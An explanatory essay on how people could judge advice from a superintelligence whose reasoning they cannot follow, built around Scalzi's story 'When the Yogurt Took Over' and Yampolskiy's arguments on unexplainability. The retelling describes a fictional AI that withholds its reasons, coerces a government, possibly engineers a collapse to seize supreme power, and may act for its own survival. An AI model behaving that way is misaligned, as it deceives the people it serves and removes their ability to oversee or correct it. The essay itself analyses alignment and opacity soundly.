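# Judging a superintelligence whose reasoning humans cannot follow

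## Scalzi's story and the problem it sets

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most discussion of such systems concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though the definition doesn't specify what the system runs on, whether it has experiences or what it wants. If one existed, it might advise people, or act for them, for reasons no person could follow. Patients already rely on surgeons in a similar way, and passengers on pilots, but a second surgeon can check the first one's work. With a superintelligence there may be no second expert, or at least no human one. People would have to work out what they can judge about its advice without being able to follow its reasoning. Mathematicians faced a real case in 2026, when they had to decide what to make of machine-made proofs that nobody had managed to read through.

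*When the Yogurt Took Over*, a comic story of about a thousand words by the American science-fiction writer John Scalzi, covers most of this problem. Scalzi wrote it as a lark for his blog, according to Barnes & Noble's *Where to Read the Stories That Inspired Netflix's Love, Death & Robots*. It was online by 6 October 2010, when another blogger quoted it in *Staying Sane* (2010). It also appears in Subterranean Press' *Miniatures eBook*, a collection published on 31 December 2016 (Kirkus Reviews, 2016). Netflix released a six-minute animated version in March 2019 as an episode of its anthology series *Love, Death & Robots*.

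### What happens in the story

The narrator speaks for humanity about fifteen years after the events begin, and starts with the jokes everyone made about having rulers with culture. Behind the jokes, people wonder how they came to be ruled by a dairy product, but they don't like to ask aloud.

Scientists at a fictional institute in Dayton, Ohio, have spent years refining DNA computing, in which strands of DNA replace the silicon chips of an ordinary computer. To raise efficiency and yield, they graft one of their most advanced strains into the bacterium that ferments yogurt. The first tests look like failures. One researcher, who dislikes waste, sneaks some of the bacillus out of the lab and makes yogurt with it at home. A week later, at breakfast, the yogurt arranges her granola to spell "WE HAVE SOLVED FUSION. TAKE US TO YOUR LEADERS."

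The yogurt bargains for a factory full of curdling vats, which multiply its processing power. Within weeks it announces that it has solutions for energy, for global warming and for looking after the poor without giving up capitalism. The narrator remarks that it reveals just enough to show how much more it knows. When the government asks it to share its answers, the yogurt asks for Ohio in return (probably a private joke, since Scalzi lives there). The government refuses, and the yogurt mentions that China would hand over the whole province of Shaanxi. Within a year it has a hundred-year lease on Ohio, under which it promises to respect the residents' rights and leave foreign affairs to the United States.

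In return, the yogurt gives the government a complex economic formula. It promises that the formula will wipe out the national debt within a decade without tax increases, but only if the government follows it exactly. It warns that any deviation will bring complete economic ruin. The government agrees.

Within five years the global economy has collapsed everywhere except Ohio. The yogurt points out that it gave a warning. The government explains that its best economists, people with Nobel prizes, had said the formula needed tweaking. The yogurt replies that the economists, like all humans, are too close to the problem to solve it. The government offers to make the yogurt an economic adviser, but it declines, saying that it no longer gives advice and that anyone who wants its help must hand over control. When the government says it can't do that, the yogurt says it hopes the government has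 stocked up on canned goods. Six months later the government declares martial law and gives the yogurt supreme executive power. Other countries, in worse shape, soon do the same.

The yogurt addresses the world on television. One of its factory workers, "absurdly happy and well-fed", steps forward with a plan as thick as an old Manhattan phone book. The yogurt tells people to follow this plan exactly too, and says that this time it will have them shot if they don't.

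Ten years later, humanity is healthy and rich. Nobody lacks material goods, and everybody contributes. After the first couple of years, the yogurt let people run their own administration again, and it now steps in only for small adjustments. No one argues with it or changes its formulas.

The narrator is still uneasy. Some people privately suspect that the yogurt foresaw what human vanity would do to the first formula, and counted on it to take power. Others think that it is looking after its own survival, and that keeping people content and under control is the easiest way to do so. In the last few weeks the yogurt has begun launching rockets and building something in low orbit. When people ask what it is, the yogurt says it is a spaceship design that it has been thinking about. The ship will go to the moon first, but the moon is not the main goal. When people offer to help, the yogurt answers,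 "NO, WE'VE GOT THIS," and will say no more. The narrator concludes that life from Earth is going to the stars, but that it may not be human life.

### The reason nobody gets

The humans never receive a reason they could check. The debt formula comes with a promise and a threat but no derivation. The second plan is as thick as a phone book, but people can carry out its instructions without learning the reason for any of them. They get only a few words about the spaceship. The closest thing to an explanation in the story is the remark that any human is too close to the problem. That remark is about the economists and doesn't identify the step in the formula that their changes damaged, so an economist who wanted to learn from the collapse would have had nothing to work with.

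The humans never ask for a reason either. The government asks for answers, for the yogurt's terms, and for an adviser. Later, people ask what the thing in orbit is and whether they can help with it. Nobody asks why the formula works, so the reader can't tell whether the yogurt chose not to explain it or whether no human could have understood the explanation. The yogurt's remark about humans points towards the second reading, but it makes that remark just before demanding control of the economy, which is a reason to be careful with it. The difference matters because a government that suspects a seller of withholding an explanation can make the explanation part of the deal, and the yogurt had already shown that it would trade answers for land. If no human could have understood the explanation, bargaining for it would have been pointless.

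The yogurt uses the word "follow" only to mean carrying out a plan. Following a piece of reasoning is different, because it means seeing, step by step, why the conclusion holds, well enough to notice an error. The yogurt demands that people carry out its plan even though they cannot follow the reasoning behind it, or at least have never had the chance to try.

The definition includes noticing errors because a student who has memorized a proof can recite every line without following it, and would recite a misprint just as confidently. The economists are a harder case because they believed they had noticed errors. Perhaps they followed the formula and found a real flaw in it, or perhaps they didn't follow it and mistook something strange for an error. The two would have felt much the same to them, so even an expert's sense of having found an error doesn't prove that the expert is able to recognize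 one when the material is at the limit of their expertise.

The collapse is evidence for the second possibility, but weaker evidence than the government seems to think. The yogurt had predicted that the exact formula would clear the debt within ten years and that any deviation would bring ruin. The economy fell apart within five years, but nobody had run the unaltered formula, so events tested only the warning about deviating. If the formula had been worthless but carried the same warning, the yogurt could still have blamed whatever the economists changed. Ohio escaped the collapse, which suggests that the yogurt knew something about running an economy. But the yogurt held the lease there, and Scalzi doesn't say whether Ohio used the formula.

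### Three questions

Someone deciding what to do with advice of this kind wants to know whether the system's claim is true, whether its plan will have the promised effect, and whether people share its aim. The third question is about alignment. A system is aligned when its aims agree with those of the people it acts for.

Alignment in this sense is different from obedience. The yogurt turns down a government job and takes orders from nobody, but it could still be aligned. The definition also depends on which people it refers to. The yogurt's management may have suited the residents of Ohio very well while the rest of the world collapsed. Knowing how the yogurt came about doesn't help anyone judge whether it is aligned, because nobody chose its aims. The scientists wanted efficiency and yield, and they thought the experiment had failed.

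It is tempting to treat the three questions as one large question about whether to trust the yogurt. The story is useful because the answers come apart in it. (A made-up case can establish that much, since a single coherent example is enough. It can't establish how often the answers would come apart in life, and Scalzi was free to make his yogurt as competent as he liked.)

When the yogurt hands over the debt formula, it claims that the debt will be gone in a decade if the government follows the formula exactly. Even if an infallible referee had confirmed that claim, the government would have been wrong to expect the debt to disappear. The outcome depended on what ministers and economists did with the formula over ten years, and the economists were going to change it. The referee's confirmation also would not have shown the yogurt's motive, because the yogurt could have provided a correct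 formula either to help the government or in the expectation that the government would spoil it.

The ten good years answer the question about effect, at least for the second plan, since people follow it and prosper. This does little to show that the first formula was sound, because the second plan was a different document, and by then the yogurt was in charge and had threatened to shoot people who departed from the text. Nor does a plan's success show that the theory behind it is correct, since plans sometimes work for reasons their makers never thought of. As for the aim, after a decade the narrator still can't say whether the yogurt pities people or merely finds them easier to manage when they are happy. So far, both motives would have led it to treat people in much the same way. The rockets are alarming because the two motives may now lead to different treatment. If people's contentment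 was only ever a means to the yogurt's survival, a yogurt that can leave the planet may have less use for it. Everything the yogurt tells people about the spaceship could be accurate, and they still wouldn't know its purpose.

The scene with the economists bears most directly on the question about aim, though they are easy to overlook because they are human. Nothing in the story suggests that they wanted anything except what the government wanted, a country out of debt, so in that sense they were aligned. But as far as anyone can tell, they were wrong about the formula, and their changes preceded the worst economic disaster in the story's history. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than a committee of Nobel laureates, but it could still mean well and be mistaken about how an economy will respond to some measure. Even if we knew that its aims were good, we would still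 have to find out whether its claims were true and whether its plan would work.

The three questions are still connected. A false claim about how an economy works will usually spoil a plan built on it, and a plan that fails even when people follow it exactly is evidence against the claim. Aim matters to the other two questions because it affects how much people can trust what the system says. If the government had known that the yogurt was both aligned and competent, the yogurt's assurance about the formula would have been good evidence even to people who couldn't follow any of it. Without that knowledge, the government had to allow that the yogurt might only be trying to persuade it.

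The first message was a better opportunity to test the yogurt. People who understood nothing of its physics could have asked it for a reactor design, built the reactor, and measured whether more energy came out than went in. A positive result would have settled one claim without anyone relying on the yogurt's honesty. They would have learned little about the debt formula, because the only comparable trial of that was on the economy they lived in, but they would have had some independent evidence about the yogurt. Scalzi mentions no reactor before they lease out Ohio.

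## What it can mean that humans cannot follow a system's reasoning

The government in Scalzi's story ends up with a formula and no reason for it, which can happen in several different ways. The system may withhold its reasoning, or nobody may be able to see inside it. The reasoning may be too long to read. It may rest on ideas that nobody has learned yet, or that no human could ever learn. People tend to describe all five in the same words ("we can't understand it"), even though a solution to one often does nothing for another.

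### Five conditions and their remedies

Reasoning is withheld when the system has a reason that a person could follow and doesn't give it. Withholding can be hard to recognize, as a case from mathematics shows. In 1637 Pierre de Fermat asserted that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but he published no proof. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Charlesworth (2014), uses the case to distinguish being right from being able to deduce that one is right. Fermat was right, but his readers couldn't tell whether he was holding back a proof or only thought he had one. The remedy for withholding is to get the reason from whoever has it, by payment, bargaining or a court order.

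A system is opaque when the person judging it can't see its inner workings, even if those workings are simple. This can happen without anyone keeping a secret. Most people can't say how they recognize a face, even if they try. Opacity also depends on who is looking. A tic-tac-toe program is opaque to an opponent who sees only the board, but not to a programmer who can read its source code. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) calls such a program explainable in every sense.

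The philosopher Paul Humphreys built this relativity into his definition of "epistemic opacity", which he applied to computer simulations in 2009. He calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. Beisbart (2021) roughly describes opaque simulations as having workings that are difficult to access. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) gives a more practical definition, under which a process is opaque if the person who must decide can't survey the steps from input to useful output in time. That definition also covers reasoning that is fully visible but very long. Hidden workings and long reasoning are better treated separately here, because inspection, or a "glassbox" design whose internal processes people can see, is a remedy for hidden workings but doesn't make a long argument shorter.

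Reasoning is unsurveyable when it is too long for any person to read and check, even if each step is easy. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published the first proof of the Four Colour Theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. They relied on a computer to work through the proof's many cases. A shorter proof would be the best remedy. Failing that, people can hand the checking to a machine or divide the reading among themselves, though then no single reader follows the whole argument.

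Some reasoning is too advanced for people now but learnable. Fermat could not have followed Andrew Wiles's proof of his 1637 claim, which came more than 350 years later and uses algebraic geometry that nobody had in Fermat's time. With enough years of instruction, he presumably could have learned to follow it. Teaching can close this kind of gap, but too slowly to help a minister who must decide by Friday whether to act on a system's advice.

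The remaining possibility is cognitive closure, in which a mind cannot form the concepts a certain truth requires, however long it tries. Nobody can spell out a human example, since doing so would show that somebody had the concept, but a cat can watch chess all its life without grasping checkmate. Neither disclosing the reasoning nor teaching it would help, so people would have to either alter the human mind or judge the system's advice without understanding the reasoning behind it. Charlesworth's list of possible reasoners includes humans with surgically implanted memory chips, but more memory wouldn't obviously supply a missing concept.

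Several of these conditions can hold at once. Suppose a company withholds the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a court orders the company to publish them. The public now has billions of numbers that nobody can read. The weights are no longer secret, and specialists may learn something from them, but most people still cannot follow the system's reasoning, which was what they cared about.

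### Which condition the yogurt presents

Taken literally, the yogurt's remark that any human is too close to the problem is weaker than a claim of cognitive closure, though it sounds like one because it covers everybody and offers no hope of improvement. Being too close to a problem is usually a matter of perspective, and a person who is too close can often see the answer once somebody points it out. The yogurt also speaks of solving the problem, and people follow plenty of solutions they would never have found.

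The other evidence in the story fits withholding at least as well. When the government asks for answers, the yogurt replies, "WE NEED PAYMENT," as any seller might. It also won't say what the spaceship is for, though a spaceship's purpose can normally be stated in a sentence.

Some of the other conditions fit Scalzi's story less well. A government department could read a plan the size of a phone book in a week, so length isn't the obstacle. The yogurt's factory is surely opaque to the people outside it, but nobody in the story tries to inspect it. Readers also can't tell whether people could learn the theory behind the formula, since nobody asks to be taught it.

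None of this rules out closure, since a yogurt that drives hard bargains could also be right about the limits of human minds. But the government should have tried the simplest remedy first and asked for a derivation. If the yogurt had supplied one, and the best economists had studied it for years with the yogurt's patient help and still couldn't follow it, the government would have had its first real evidence of a limit in human understanding.

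### The argument from compression

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that we can know in advance that some of a superintelligence's decisions will be impossible to explain. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it.

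As Yampolskiy observes, a complete copy of the system always counts as an accurate explanation, though a useless one. So if "comprehensible" means comprehensible to some human, a decision that is unexplainable is also incomprehensible, and the reverse. Unexplainability and incomprehensibility differ mainly in how he argues for each.

His case for unexplainable decisions begins with a mortgage lender. A neural network looks at a hundred features of an applicant and approves or refuses the loan. A report of all hundred features and all the network's weights wouldn't be much use to anyone, so the system names the one or two features that mattered most. That explanation is inaccurate, he argues, because the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on the top two alone might have gone the other way. He then generalizes:

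1. A decision depends entirely on the input and the system's model, so an accurate explanation must keep all the information in them that is relevant to the decision.
2. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model.
3. An explanation that is both accurate and useful is therefore a lossless compression, a shorter description from which one could recover everything relevant.
4. An integer can encode any combination of input and model, and no method can compress every integer without loss.
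5. So some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and useful.

The mathematics in step 4 is sound, and counting is enough to check it. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string), so no scheme can give each of the eight its own shorter code. In general, there are 2ᴺ strings of length N and 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so at least one string of every length cannot be compressed. Most strings cannot be shortened by much, if at all. Fewer than one in 512 can be shortened by ten digits or more, since only 2ᴺ⁻⁹ − 1 codes are that short.

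The counting argument establishes that incompressible strings exist, but most possible strings look like records of coin tosses, which people rarely need explained. A table of Mars's position on ten thousand nights is also long, yet nearly all of it follows from Newton's laws and a few starting values. To apply the argument to decisions that people care about, Yampolskiy needs a further premise, that those decisions are more like the coin tosses than the table. He comes closest to offering one when he observes that modern networks have billions of weights, but the number of weights doesn't show how much pattern they contain.

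The first premise is also too demanding, depending on what counts as relevant. Suppose the lender's system adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 600, and an applicant's income and debts leave her at 500. If the remaining 98 features can add at most 60 points in total, her income and debts fully explain the refusal. The report leaves out nearly the whole model and is still correct about why she didn't get the loan. If the other features could have added 150 points, the report misleads her in the way Yampolskiy describes. In a neural network the features interact, so a limit like this is harder to find, and for some applicants there won't be one. But whether a short explanation is good enough has to be judged case by case.

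His view has some merit. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know how the system reached its decision as well as whether the decision was justified. The network might have refused her because of her postcode, even though her debts would have been reason enough. A two-feature report could then give a sound justification without showing what the system was responding to, and that question is close to the one about aim.

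Yampolskiy considers whether the system could limit itself to decisions it knows it can explain. He rejects this because it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which might reduce safety. This is a real drawback, but people often accept similar ones. A city may well prefer a bridge its engineers can check to a slightly cheaper one they can't, and it doesn't know that the cheaper bridge is better until somebody checks it.

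### The argument from human limits

His case for incomprehensible decisions starts from a different idea of explanation. Ideally, he writes, an explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a proof that a chess system's queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves would explain the sacrifice. His next premise is that decisions and their proofs can be arbitrarily complex, so an explanation may be too long to survey or too hard to understand.

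He also argues from the limits of human ability. Some information takes a certain level of intelligence to understand, which is why universities set entrance exams. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission, prospective mathematicians average 163 and historians 148. Nobody has ever tested above an IQ of 250, so nobody could understand a concept that required a higher one. Human short-term memory also holds only about seven items. He concludes that for some decisions, no human will completely understand any accurate explanation.

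The difficulty of the chess explanation depends on the position. If each of the attacker's moves leaves only one legal reply, the explanation is a single line of play that a club player could check in a few minutes. If the defender has three replies at each of eleven turns, there are 177,147 lines, and nobody will read them all. This explanation is unsurveyable because it has so many lines, but each line is easy, so a modest program could check it. Another of his examples is unsurveyable in the same way. Engineers could in principle convert any AI system into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements, and he remarks that people could read the result without understanding it.

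The chess example also conflicts with the mortgage example. The list of winning lines doesn't include how the system found the sacrifice, what else it considered or what its weights were, so it would be inaccurate by the standard he applies to the lender. Yet he rightly offers it as a model explanation, because it shows that the move is correct. A proof that a system's answer is right is different from an account of what the system computed, and it can be possible to have the proof even when the account would be too long to read. The proof shows that the claim is true and, in chess, that the plan will work, but it wouldn't reveal an ulterior motive if the system had one.

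The evidence about ability is weaker than it appears. Exam averages describe differences between groups of students, but they are little evidence of what no student could learn. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require an IQ of 250, and Yampolskiy doesn't name such a concept. People can also write things down, so their reasoning isn't limited to the seven items they can hold in working memory.

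Yampolskiy also appeals to the theory of computation, where weaker kinds of machine can't recognize patterns that stronger kinds can. Writing things down matters here too, because a machine with a fixed number of internal states needs extra memory, such as a stack of notes it can add to and take from, to check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length. Yampolskiy grants that humans with unlimited time would in theory belong to the same class as a superintelligent machine, and claims only that they would fail in practice. That may be all that matters to someone who needs an answer this year, but a shortage of time and memory has different remedies from an inability to form the concepts.

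Yampolskiy's last argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem states that any consistent formal system of a certain kind, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable, so it cannot prove some arithmetical truths. He argues that if we match decisions to conjectures about numbers, and explanations to proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. He admits that the matching may not preserve what the decisions mean, and it doesn't show that any decision worth explaining corresponds to an unprovable conjecture. Whether a statement is provable also depends on the system. Goodstein's theorem, about sequences of whole numbers, can't be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic but can be proved in set theory. And if a system contains no proof of a statement, a superintelligence working in that system has no proof either,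 so there is no reason of that kind for people to fail to follow.

In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that "impossible" sometimes means that somebody has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms, and sometimes only that the speaker can't see any way to do it. On the arguments so far, explaining a superintelligence's important decisions is impossible only in the second sense, unlike compressing every string, which has been proved impossible.

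### What Charlesworth's theorem proves

Yampolskiy also relies on the Comprehensibility Theorem, which Charlesworth published in 2006 and explained at length in 2014. It concerns halting problems, which involve determining whether a given program will ever stop. Some mathematical problems can be restated this way. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one, so proving that the program never stops amounts to proving Fermat's theorem.

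The theorem concerns an agent A, which may be a person, a group or a machine, and a piece of software S that tries to answer halting problems, perhaps very badly. If A can correctly deduce certain facts about when S is right, A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's capability for solving halting problems. A proves the answer to at least one halting problem that S does not settle.

The idea of the proof is to build a contrary program out of S. Call it S′. It asks S whether S′ will halt, and does the opposite. If S answers that S′ will halt, S′ runs forever. If S answers that it won't, S′ halts. If S never answers, S′ waits forever. So S is bound to be either wrong about S′ or silent. Now suppose that A can prove, for any program, whether S makes a mistake about it, and can also prove what S answers when it does answer. If A proves that S is mistaken about S′, the truth is the opposite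 of S's answer. If A proves that S makes no mistake, S must be silent, and S′ runs forever. Either way, A gets the right answer and S doesn't. (Charlesworth's full version uses formal proofs in an extension of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, because informal reasoning about what one can prove slides easily into paradox.)

If S simulated A perfectly, it would have exactly A's capability. A then couldn't correctly deduce that S lacked that capability, so A couldn't have had all those proofs about S. The result is a limit on self-knowledge, with "correctly deduce" meant very strictly. A may be wrong about everything else, but must be able to supply correct proofs about S for each of infinitely many possible inputs. To turn the result into a limit on understanding one's own mind, Charlesworth needs a thesis he draws from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully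 understanding a phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that simulates it. He takes no position on whether the thesis is true, and concludes that the theorem appears to restrict only an agent's deductive comprehension of itself.

The theorem also implies that if a superintelligent program settled every halting problem that humans can settle, humans couldn't have a complete set of proofs about where it goes right and wrong. But people don't need such a set to follow a piece of reasoning. Mathematicians can follow Wiles's proof without being able to predict what he would say about every other problem. Yampolskiy infers from the theorem that a system which doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself, but his own chess system is a counterexample, since it can set out the forced mate without any theorem about its workings.

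*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019), a later paper by the same author, asks whether human cognition could ever fully comprehend its own input and output. He argues that either cognition isn't computational or it has a blind spot of this kind, or both. He explains that Gödel's incompleteness theorem can't settle the matter because applying it to people would require them to be infallible and to reason only by formal rules. In a standard formal system, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, including 0 = 1, whereas people contradict themselves and continue to reason. In experiments he cites, a third of the participants estimated magnitudes wrongly by roughly 30,000 per cent. The result again concerns people's knowledge of themselves.

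Panigrahy and Sharan have since reported, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They note that this holds under strict mathematical definitions. For example, an accurate system must never make a false claim, though it may decline to answer. No human adviser has ever met that standard. The result also doesn't address whether people could follow the reasoning behind a particular answer.

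### How much detail understanding requires

Yampolskiy writes that there is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it, and sometimes he is right. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the Four Colour Theorem that mathematicians widely accepted until 1890, when Percy Heawood pointed out a flaw. Kempe's readers had almost understood the proof, but they had missed a particular gap in the argument, and a complete record of what went on in Kempe's brain wouldn't have helped them find it.

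This suggests that "relevant" is the important word in Humphreys's definition. Which elements of a process a person needs to know depends on what they are trying to find out. Someone checking the queen sacrifice needs to know the defender's replies but not the weights. Finding out whether the lender's network discriminates may require knowing a good deal about the weights and hardly anything about the applicant's debts.

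"100% accurate" leaves no room for such choices, and human explanations don't meet that standard either, as Yampolskiy himself says. He cites experiments on patients with divided brains, who make up reasons for what they have already done, and infers that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. If so, it can't distinguish a superintelligence from a surgeon. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) similarly argues that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and partly opaque to themselves, since people can track the inputs and outputs of many brain processes that they have no access to. For a very long time, people used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms like these, where they could see only the beginning and the end.

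This is a convincing reply to the demand for full detail, up to a point. People have always relied on processes they don't understand, but relying on a process isn't the same as following it. Someone can reliably expect a night's sleep to improve her temper without knowing why, but she couldn't spot an error in an explanation of it. Following a process requires understanding enough of the relevant steps to notice when one is wrong, which is more than she understands but much less than a complete description of her brain.

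An opaque colleague may also differ from an opaque machine in being able to take responsibility. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that the trust that science depends on is possible only towards agents who can take responsibility for their actions and choices. If that is right, patients can accept not knowing a surgeon's reasoning partly because the surgeon has to answer for the operation. The government in Scalzi's story could have held its economists to account for changing the formula, but it was in no position to hold the yogurt to account after giving it supreme executive power.

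## The comparison with a dog and its owner

A dog that goes to the vet for a vaccination gets a car ride, a strange-smelling room and a needle. Its owner is protecting it from a disease it might catch next year, and has no way of telling it so. The example appeals to people who doubt that humans could understand a superintelligence, because the dog lives alongside a more capable mind and depends on it without having access to its reasons. Written out as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

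1. A dog cannot grasp why its owner takes it to the vet.
2. A superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to dogs.
3. So humans could not grasp a superintelligence's reasons.

This is a claim of cognitive closure, and it is too broad even if both premises are true. A dog that sees its owner pick up the lead and runs to the door has some idea of what the owner is about to do. So the analogy could show at most that some of a superintelligence's reasons would be beyond us. The second premise is also vague, because the comparison could be about power, affection or understanding. The argument works only if it is about understanding, which is not what most of the people who made the comparison famous had in mind.

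### Where the comparison comes from

The English writer Samuel Butler made the comparison in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius" and published in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler argues that people are creating their own successors, and that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expects the machines to treat people kindly. He thinks people treat their animals well on the whole because they depend on them, and the machines will depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He concedes that machines may one day manage reproduction themselves, and he ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. Butler used the line again in *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, in a passage about the danger that people will accept such a future. In both places the comparison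 is about rank and treatment. Butler doesn't ask whether people would understand the machines, and he seems to assume that he already understands them quite well, since he says their minds will be perpetually calm.

In the 1890s, the American philosopher William James applied the comparison to understanding. His lecture *Is Life Worth Living?* defends trust in an unseen spiritual world. Our dogs, he writes, are "in our human life but not of it". In his example, his terrier bites a boy, and the boy's father demands damages. The dog can be present throughout the negotiations and watch the money change hands without suspecting that any of it concerns him. James suggests that a wider world may surround ours in the same way. He claims only that it may, and much of the lecture defends acting on a "maybe". Someone who argues that humans will certainly fail to understand a superintelligence needs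 to show more than this possibility.

The most quoted version of the comparison comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he easily could, that he saw no limit to what machines could do, and that he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Earlier in the interview, Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him, and Shannon said he was rooting for machines.

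The two answers later became one quotation. Fehlinger (2001) passed on the joined version in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, within a week of Shannon's death. *Omni* had printed the interview in a slightly different form, so the magazine may have joined the answers. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* has since presented the quotation as a warning about superintelligent AI. In the interview Shannon was talking cheerfully about friendship, and according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, based on a visit in 1989, he doubted that machines would take over. His remark is some evidence that an eminent engineer expected machines to surpass people by a wide margin, but not that he thought people couldn't follow the machines' reasoning.

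### Two car rides

Suppose one owner drives her dog for twenty minutes to the vet, and another drives his dog for twenty minutes to a lay-by outside town and abandons it there. Until the cars stop, the two dogs may have had exactly the same experience. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. A quiet drive is equally likely whether the owner plans to visit the vet or abandon the dog, so the dog cannot learn which from the drive, however closely it watches the road.

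The first few minutes after the car stops may mislead the dog. If it judged by them, it would get both cases wrong, because at the vet's a stranger holds it down and hurts it, while at the lay-by there is long grass to run about in.

James describes a third destination, the laboratory. As a medical student he saw dogs strapped to a board for vivisection. Such a dog, he thought, could see nothing redeeming in what was happening, although the experimenters hoped to relieve the future suffering of animals and people. He writes that if the dog could only glimpse their purpose, everything heroic in it would acquiesce. Perhaps it would, but the experiment would still not benefit the dog. The vet and the experimenter may both have good reasons that a dog can't grasp, but only the vet is acting for the good of the dog on the table. The vet example sounds reassuring because it assumes from the start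 that the dog is being taken for treatment. People who are told only that a superintelligence has reasons beyond their understanding have learned nothing yet about whether it is acting for their benefit.

The dog's history with its owner is evidence about her aim, even though the ride is not. Suppose she has fed it every day for six years, brought it home from every previous drive and sat up with it when it was ill. People who do that are less likely than others to leave a dog at the roadside. The history isn't proof, since keeping a dog may have been easy for her during those six years and may not be now. The narrator of Scalzi's story has the same kind of evidence from ten good years under the yogurt, but those years don't prove what the yogurt intends once the rockets go up.

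A dog can use this evidence without knowing anything about vaccines, but it must remember how a particular person has behaved. It also helps if the dog can tell what she did on purpose from what happened by accident. Researchers have tested dogs for similar abilities.

### What dogs do understand

Dogs are good at following a pointing finger, unlike many animals. *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* (Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2012) compared 32 dogs with 20 chimpanzees. A person pointed at an object that she wanted but couldn't reach, and the animal, which could reach it, had to fetch that particular object. The study found that the dogs understood the gesture and the chimpanzees didn't. Dogs' responses to pointing also depend on context and tone of voice. *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice* (Scheider,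 Grassmann and colleagues, 2011) found that dogs searched more persistently after a point if they had previously found food in that setting, and searched more when the person's voice was high and informative than when it was low and commanding.

It is less clear how a dog understands the gesture. It may take pointing as a message, or it may have learned that food is often near the end of a human arm. Espinosa, Hare and colleagues (2024), in *Data from ManyDogs 1*, write that researchers still disagree about this. Dogs with less exposure to people, such as those in shelters, follow pointing relatively poorly, and *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* (2025) cites this as evidence that experience may explain much of the skill.

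The evidence about intentions is more direct. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 51 pet dogs, tested one at a time, stood behind a transparent partition while an experimenter passed them treats through a gap. She then stopped passing treats for one of three reasons. In the unwilling condition, she brought a treat to the gap, pulled it away with a "ha-ha!" and put it on the floor in front of her. In the clumsy condition, she dropped it with an "oops!". In the blocked condition, she couldn't pass it through because a second experimenter had closed the gap. Each time, the treat ended up on her side of the partition, and the dog was free to walk round and take it. The researchers reasoned that a dog that recognized the teasing as deliberate would hesitate, since she evidently didn't want it to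 have the treat.

The dogs waited longest in the unwilling condition, which took up an average of 43 per cent of a dog's total waiting time, compared with 32 per cent for the clumsy condition and 25 per cent for the blocked one. They also sat or lay down 17 times, 11 of them in the unwilling condition. But they may have been reacting to the experimenter's words or tone of voice. She also knew which condition she was performing and, as Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge, could have given other cues without meaning to.

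Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, removed some of these cues. Their experimenter kept a neutral face and said nothing, and a closed barrier stopped the dogs from going round to the food. If the dogs could tell the difference, they should give up sooner on someone who was teasing them than on someone who was fumbling. Across two experiments with 96 dogs, they reacted more impatiently to the teasing, and automatic 3D tracking of their movements also showed the difference. Dogs probably detect something about whether a person is withholding food on purpose, though this could still be a learned response to certain movements. It didn't seem to affect them much afterwards, as the researchers found no measurable preference for either experimenter in a later test.

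Even on a generous reading, these results concern only what a person is doing at that moment. Schünemann and colleagues use a distinction from philosophy between an intention in action, such as walking the dog now, and a prior intention, such as planning to walk it tomorrow. Pulling back a sausage expresses an intention in action. The owner who drives to the vet is carrying out a prior intention, which she formed when she booked the appointment. Her trip makes sense only to someone who knows that an injection today can prevent an illness next year. A dog that recognized every intention in action still couldn't use this ability to tell the two drivers apart, because both are driving on purpose.

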